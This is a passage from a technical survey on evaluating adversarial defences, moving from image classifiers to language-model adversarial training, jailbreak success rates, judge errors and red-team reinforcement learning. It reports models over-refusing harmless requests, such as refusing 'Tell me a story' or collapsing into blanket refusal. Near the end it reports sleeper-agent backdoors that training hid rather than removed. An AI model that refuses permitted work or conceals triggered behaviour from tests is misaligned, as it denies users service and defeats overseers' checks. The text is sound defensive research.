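| None (undefended) | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Every defended network beats the undefended one on the held-out attacks, so the defence as a whole is not misdirected. But increasing the budget from 4 to 16 raises the score on ℓ∞ attacks by 17 points and lowers the held-out score by about 5, so the added strength is misdirected. A developer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would keep strengthening the signal, which is a good reason to run the held-out tests at several strengths.

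Kang and colleagues attribute the fall in the held-out score to the network fitting ℓ∞ changes at the expense of others. Lower clean accuracy may explain the fall between budgets of 4 and 16, where both measures drop by 11% of their value. By 32, the held-out score has fallen by 25% and clean accuracy by only 16%, which supports their explanation better.

Training on ℓ2 attacks generalised further, with a best held-out score of 50.7. Training on both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks took twice the computation and reached 50.9. Training on more kinds of attack therefore doesn't necessarily make a model robust to a wider range of them.

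More recent results also show very uneven protection. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ2 attacks against 12 attack types. Its average accuracy was 44.3%, but accuracy against individual attacks ranged from 0.8% to 80.3%, so the average is a poor guide to whether any particular attacker will succeed. Accuracy was lowest against StAdv, which shifts pixels to slightly different positions. The network classified only 0.1% of images correctly under all 12 attacks.

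They also fine-tuned a similar network on StAdv alone. This table gives accuracies before and after.

| Network | Clean | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | Colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ℓ2 attacks | 91.2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 |
| Then fine-tuned on StAdv | 80.9 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 |

The right baseline for judging the fine-tuning is the network just before it, rather than an undefended network. Compared with that baseline, the fine-tuned network was much less robust to ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Further fine-tuning on ℓ∞ attacks then cut accuracy under StAdv from 54.5% to 11.2%.

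Dai and colleagues propose a penalty on how far an attack moves the network's logits. Adding it to the original ℓ2 training raised accuracy under StAdv from 2.1% to 48.2%, with no StAdv examples in training. The penalty also reduced the damage from later fine-tuning. The StAdv gain needs further checking, because the test used only a 20-step attack and a penalty on the logits could make gradients less useful to the attack. The smaller gain under ℓ∞ attacks, from 28.4% to 34.0%, is better supported because it was measured with the full AutoAttack suite.

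### AutoAttack and its current standing

AutoAttack is the usual starting point for a sweep on images. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced it as a set of four attacks with fixed settings: Square Attack, two versions of APGD with different losses, and FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The paper argues for variety because some attacks fail badly on particular models.

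AutoAttack can give a much lower score than PGD. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained with a single-step method scored 51.3% against 50-step PGD and 42.4% against AutoAttack. AutoAttack's fixed settings also make results easier to compare, as long as nobody changes them. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) dropped FAB and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40, which raised scores about half a point above those on the public RobustBench leaderboard. Such changes have little effect on comparisons within a table if every row is tested the same way.

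*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack remains the standard tool behind RobustBench. However, it is no longer clearly the strongest attack. *Adversarial Frontiers* chose combinations of attacks using 17 defences and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 passes through the network per image, the new combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 defences for ℓ∞ attacks, 12 for ℓ2 and all 13 for ℓ1.

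The differences are small for ℓ∞ attacks. On a scale where 100% means matching the best attack in the paper's pool at every budget, AutoAttack scored at least 98.3% on each held-out defence. For ℓ2 attacks its lowest score was 93.7%. The comparison somewhat favours the new combinations, because they draw on the same pool that defines 100%.

A good AutoAttack score doesn't guarantee a good result against other kinds of search. *RobustBlack* (2024) found that the model with the best AutoAttack score did worse than other leading models against black-box attacks, which have no access to the model's weights. That model combines a robust network with an ordinary one, and many black-box attacks transfer inputs from ordinary networks. In a sweep, AutoAttack covers one kind of change well, but the other kinds still need their own tests.

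### The objection that no list is complete

Attackers can always invent something that isn't on the list, so making the list longer helps only so much. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses 23 types of change on six datasets, but acknowledges that a gap remains between artificial changes and real ones. There is also no good theory for predicting how a defence will do against untested attacks. *Position* (2024) points out that when a defence works against one attack, researchers have little understanding of which others it will work against.

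The objection is correct that passing tests on held-out attacks does not certify a defence. Suppose a defence helps against all six held-out attacks. Even if those six were a random sample of all possible attacks, the result would be consistent, at the 95% level, with the defence failing to help against up to 39% of all possible attacks. The real sample is less representative than a random one, because researchers tend to pick attacks that are easy to program.

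One well-measured failure in a sweep is still enough to disprove a claim of general robustness, but it doesn't disprove a narrower claim. A network that fails against StAdv may still be robust to small changes in pixel values, and Maini and colleagues say there is no principled reason to expect a defence to work beyond the changes it trained on. The developer should therefore state which attackers the defence is meant to stop before choosing the list of attackers to test.

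Finding a misdirected signal takes less evidence than certifying a defence. It requires only one attacker the developer cares about, a fair comparison with the undefended model, and enough runs to establish that accuracy fell.

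## Applying the checks to language models

Both the attack and the comparison with the undefended model are harder for language models than for image classifiers. An attack on an image can move every pixel slightly along the gradient, but text consists of tokens (words or parts of words), which an attacker can only replace whole. An image has one correct label, whereas a language model can reply with any text, so a person or another model has to judge whether the reply is harmful.

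*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety tests do not separate whether a model has learned the right idea of harmlessness from whether that behaviour survives an attack. For instance, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Such a model fails without any attack, so testers should report the failure rate on the plain request alongside the rate under attack.

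Automatic attacks on text are also weak. Schwinn and colleagues note that these attacks typically succeed far less than 100% of the time, even on undefended models, and that human attackers still do better. A low attack success rate is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for text than for images.

### Which checks carry over

| Check | What still works | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Pair test and covariance test | Both work on sampled replies | The prompts must include harmless requests |
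| Loss before and after the attack | The log-probability of a harmful reply can serve as the loss | Attacks that compute no loss need a judge's score |
| Tests for masking | More steps, random search and transferred attacks | A planted secret replaces the unlimited budget |
| Inner-product and re-attack tests | Gradients are available for a chosen harmful reply | A judge has to confirm the result on freely written replies |
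| Strength sweep | The design is the same | The share of harmless requests answered replaces clean accuracy |
| Held-out attackers | The design is the same | Attackers get equal numbers of queries or equal computation, because text has no common ε |

Schwinn and colleagues point out that the unlimited-budget test doesn't carry over from images, because even unconstrained attacks often can't break a language model without considerable manual effort. As a substitute, they suggest training a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a secret input. The tester then knows that a successful prompt exists, so a failure must be the attack's fault. (The secret has to be one that a sound attack could find. A long random string that gives no hint until it is complete would defeat any search.)

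They also suggest narrow goals, such as getting a model to use a slur, which a simple text search can detect without a judge. They acknowledge that this could widen the gap between research and real attacks. Many models comply with harmful requests put in the past tense, a weakness that people discovered without using automatic attacks.

The inner-product test also needs some care, because h is the weight gradient of the log-probability of one particular harmful reply. An update can make that reply less likely while leaving the model just as likely to give the same harmful help in different words.

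### Training on continuous attacks

GCG, a widely used attack, appends a string of tokens to a request and swaps them one at a time to make a harmful reply more likely. One attack takes about 2,570 model evaluations, which is too many for most training runs. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) changed the tokens' embeddings instead. Ten gradient steps were enough, as in PGD, although the altered embeddings usually don't correspond to real text.

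Their first method, CAT, minimises

log f(harmful reply | attacked request) − log f(refusal | attacked request) − log f(good reply | ordinary request)

where f is the probability the model gives to a reply. The third term is there because a model can minimise the first two by refusing everything. Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary requests. It measures how far training has shifted the model's preference from the harmful reply to the refusal, relative to the original model, and minimises

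(shift − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.25 the target shift is 2, and with β = 0.1 it is 5, so a smaller β makes the defence stronger. (The paper prints an extra minus sign, which taken literally would reward moving away from the target. The results suggest that the slip is only in the notation.)

When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO without attacks, robustness didn't improve, so the attacks were essential. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG, with a p-value of 0.0075. That p-value is what a correlation of this size over only four models would give, and all the models were versions of a single model.

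Later tests showed that the protection was narrower. *MixAT* (2025) retrained Llama3-8B with CAT and attacked it in several ways. PAP rewrites requests using predefined persuasion strategies, while TAP and PAIR rewrite them repeatedly based on the model's replies. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Undefended | CAT |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 47.5 | 7.5 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 82.5 | 5.0 |
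| PAP | 45.0 | 30.0 |
| TAP | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| PAIR | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| At least one attack succeeds | 90.0 | 82.5 |

The defence is narrow but probably not misdirected, since the rise under PAIR is one request out of 40. After the same training, the model answered 65% of harmless requests, down from 100%.

Xhonneux and colleagues also reported a lower PAIR success rate against the CAT version of Zephyr-7B, at most 10%, than the 42.5% that *MixAT* measured on the released model. *MixAT*'s own training method starts the embedding attack from a rephrased request. With this method, at least one attack succeeded on 15% of requests to Zephyr, compared with 70% for the released CAT model. Training on rephrased requests alone left GCG with a 55% success rate, so combining them with the embedding attack mattered.

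In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) retrained Mistral-7B with CAPO. Oddly, plain harmful requests worked better on the retrained model than attacks did, succeeding 67.5% of the time, compared with 55% for GCG and 25% for AutoDAN, which evolves whole prompts. An attacker can always fall back on the plain request, so a test with AutoDAN alone would have overstated robustness by at least 42.5 percentage points. The model may have learned to refuse prompts that look like attacks.

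Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attribute the remaining failures on past-tense and translated requests to a training dataset that covers too few kinds of request. In their account, training already finds strong attacks near each request in the dataset, so more attack steps wouldn't fix the problem. They use a second language model to generate prompts likely to lead to a given harmful reply, keep the 16 most effective for each behaviour, and run embedding attacks on those. They report considerably better robustness than with CAT.

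*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers some theory for why training on embedding attacks helps against text attacks. For a simplified model, it proves an upper bound on the error under attack that falls as the embedding budget used in training grows.

### Blanket refusal

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Xhonneux and colleagues found a partial case of this in R2D2, an earlier defence that trains on GCG attacks. R2D2 refused the command "Tell me a story" but answered a politely worded question about how to build a bomb. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so the objective had rewarded refusing commands. Training longer on the same data would strengthen the model's tendency to refuse commands, whether or not they were harmful.

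A model can refuse nearly everything in conversation and still score well on standard multiple-choice ability tests such as MMLU, because safety tests usually put the request in the model's chat format and multiple-choice tests usually don't. Harmless requests should therefore use the same format and style as the harmful ones.

Zhang and colleagues' results show how much the harmless requests matter. Their method, WARDEN, gives each attacked example a weight proportional to exp(loss/T). If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, the one with a loss of 3 gets 29% of the weight at T = 10 and 71% at T = 1. One version of WARDEN recomputes T at each step. The table shows the effect of adding this version to CAPO, with all figures in percentages.

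| Model | Training | Average attack success | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.6 | 97.5 | 58.2 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO with WARDEN | 12.1 | 47.5 | 56.5 |
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 44.1 | 97.5 | 51.5 |
| Mistral-7B | CAPO with WARDEN | 20.6 | 95.0 | 52.4 |

Attack success fell by about half on both models. But Zephyr went from answering 39 of the 40 harmless requests to answering 19, so much of its apparent gain may come from blanket refusal. Mistral still answered 38, which makes its gain far more convincing. MMLU scores barely changed on either model, so they don't show this difference.

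Forty requests are enough to detect a collapse like Zephyr's, but not small changes. If none of 40 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 7%.

### Why the judge must be independent

Suppose that a judge flags a share t of harmful replies and a share u of harmless ones. If the true attack success rate is a, then

measured success rate = t·a + u·(1 − a)

With t = 0.9 and u = 0.1, a true fall from 40% to 20% appears as a fall from 42% to 26%. The measured change is too small but has the right sign. If t = u, the judge does no better than chance, and the measured rate stays the same whatever the defence does.

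*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with human labels on 6,642 replies to attacks. On sets that were half harmful and half harmless, many judges performed close to chance. One classifier supplied with the HarmBench safety benchmark was right only 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because they were almost unanimously wrong on some kinds of request.

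These figures exaggerate the error rate in ordinary use. People labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes most of the clear refusals that any judge would get right. But whether a small gain is real depends on the hard cases, and the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of attempts an attacker makes. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, an attack that samples 100 independent harmless replies will be counted as a success 87% of the time.

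The judge's error rate can also differ between the two models. Suppose the judge flags 60% of the undefended model's replies and 50% of the defended model's, and people confirm that 80% of the first group and 96% of the second are harmful. The confirmed rate is 48% for both models, so the defence shows no gain. People should therefore check a sample of each model's replies under each attack, including some that the judge did not flag.

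The test judge should also differ from the judge that supplied the training reward. Otherwise, a model that has learned to fool that judge will look robust, just as an FGSM-trained network does when tested with FGSM.

### Group-normalised reinforcement learning

GRPO compares a group of replies to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely:

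advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose seven of eight replies are safe and get a reward of 1, while the eighth is harmful and gets 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the advantage is +0.38 for each safe reply and −2.65 for the harmful one. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward gradient.

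Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies tiny differences. If seven refusals score 0.96 and one scores 0.95, the advantages are again about +0.38 and −2.65. Random noise in the judge's scores averages out, but a consistent preference for, say, longer refusals produces a full-strength signal unrelated to safety.

As the defender improves, fewer groups contain a failure. If replies are independent and each group has eight, 57% of groups have mixed results when attacks succeed 10% of the time, 8% when they succeed 1% of the time, and 0.8% when they succeed 0.1% of the time.

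The logs can't show why successful attacks have become so rare. Suppose two defenders each face an attacker that now writes only translated requests, and each gives a harmful reply to 0.1% of them. The robust defender would fail just as rarely on role-play prompts. The weak one would fail on half of them, but its attacker has stopped writing any. In both cases the attack success rate is 0.1%, the defender's average reward is 0.999 and 0.8% of groups have mixed results.

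The attacker can also get stuck. If every attack in its training groups fails, its advantages are zero too, so it has no gradient toward a better strategy.

To tell the two cases apart, the developer can freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it from a different starting point, with a fixed amount of computation. Testing the defender on held-out attacks instead takes less computation. Running the current attacker against the undefended model isn't enough, because an attacker with a single strategy may still beat that model easily.

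### AdvGRPO from the defender's side

In the 2026 Microsoft paper *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues used GRPO to train an attacker and a defender against each other. Their method, AdvGRPO, updates the two models in turn, ten steps at a time. The defender was Qwen2.5-7B, and half of its training prompts were harmless.

A GPT-4.1 judge scored each reply from 0 to 10 for relevance to the request (a), harmfulness (c) and detail (d). The defender's rewards were

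harmful request: 1 − a(c + d)/200

harmless request: a·d/100

A detailed harmful reply with 9 on all three scores gets a reward of 0.19, and a refusal with a = 0 gets 1. A safe reply that is partly relevant and detailed (a = 5, c = 0, d = 8) gets 0.8, so a refusal scores higher than a safe, useful answer. The harmless prompts counteract this because refusing them gets 0, but only while the model still answers some of them. If all eight replies to a harmless request are refusals, their advantages are zero and the reward provides no signal for the model to start answering again.

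Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the defender on four sets of prompts that its attacker had not written. HarmBench contains harmful requests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest include disguised ones, and DAN ("do anything now") contains human-written jailbreaks. The baselines are Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender, and AdvGame, which trains two models on pairs of better and worse replies. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the last two give the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

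| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless, WildJailbreak | Harmless, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 99.2 | 95.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 98.4 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 94.4 | 81.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 88.8 | 93.6 |

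AdvGRPO lowers attack success on all four sets, which is good evidence that its signal points the right way. With the larger attacker, the relative drop in attack success was at least 75% on three sets but only 39% on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the drop on DAN was smaller because their attacker had settled on a narrow range of strategies, mostly asking for harmful details as part of a thriller or crime novel.

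An entropy bonus made the attacker's choice of tokens more random, raising the final token entropy from 1.02 to 1.60, but the attacker still relied on fictional and professional scenarios, and its success rate fell by about ten points. Token entropy is therefore a poor guide to whether the attacker is still exploring.

General ability hardly changed. MMLU went from 73.5% to 73.3% with the larger attacker, and instruction following stayed at 31.3%. But refusals of harmless WildJailbreak requests rose from 0.8% to 11.2%. AdvGame was safer than AdvGRPO on WildJailbreak and DAN, but it refused 18.8% of the harmless XSTest requests, while AdvGRPO refused 6.4%, so neither is better overall.

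The table has one AdvGRPO run per attacker, and the baseline figures come from the AdvGame paper. In a separate experiment with three seeds, WildJailbreak success had a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so the larger attacker's ten-point advantage could be chance. The same experiment gave average success rates of 21.8% with an attacker trained in advance and 32.1% without one. This is consistent with a defender learning little from weak attacks, but the second figure had a spread of 16.9 points, so three seeds are too few to establish that explanation.

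The four test sets are also fixed, so none of these attacks adapted to the finished defender. A new attacker trained against that defender would be a much harder test. On HarmBench, training raised the 14B attacker's success rate against GPT-4.1 in multi-turn conversations from 60% to 91%.

### Hidden triggers

Even a diverse attacker can miss a failure that depends on a specific trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues studied language models with a hidden bad behaviour set off by a trigger in the prompt. Adversarial training removed the behaviour on other prompts that had elicited it, but the true trigger still worked. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

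The defence would have appeared to work, judging by the failure rate on the training prompts. It would also have appeared to work in an inner-product test on similar prompts, because h would have contained no information about the trigger. More generally, a model that behaves differently on prompts it can identify as tests can pass any check that uses such prompts.

Later work suggests that other kinds of training may weaken triggers. Xhonneux and colleagues describe experiments by Stephen Casper and others with latent adversarial training, which attacks the values in a model's hidden layers instead of its prompts. In some cases, this training made models more likely to forget triggers planted through poisoned training data.

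A developer can test for this problem by planting a harmless trigger in a copy of the model, applying the planned defence, and measuring the behaviour with and without the trigger. If the behaviour disappears only without the trigger, a low attack success rate on the real model is weak evidence about triggers the attacker hasn't found. If it disappears in both cases, the evidence is encouraging but limited, because a planted trigger may be easier to remove than one the model learned another way.
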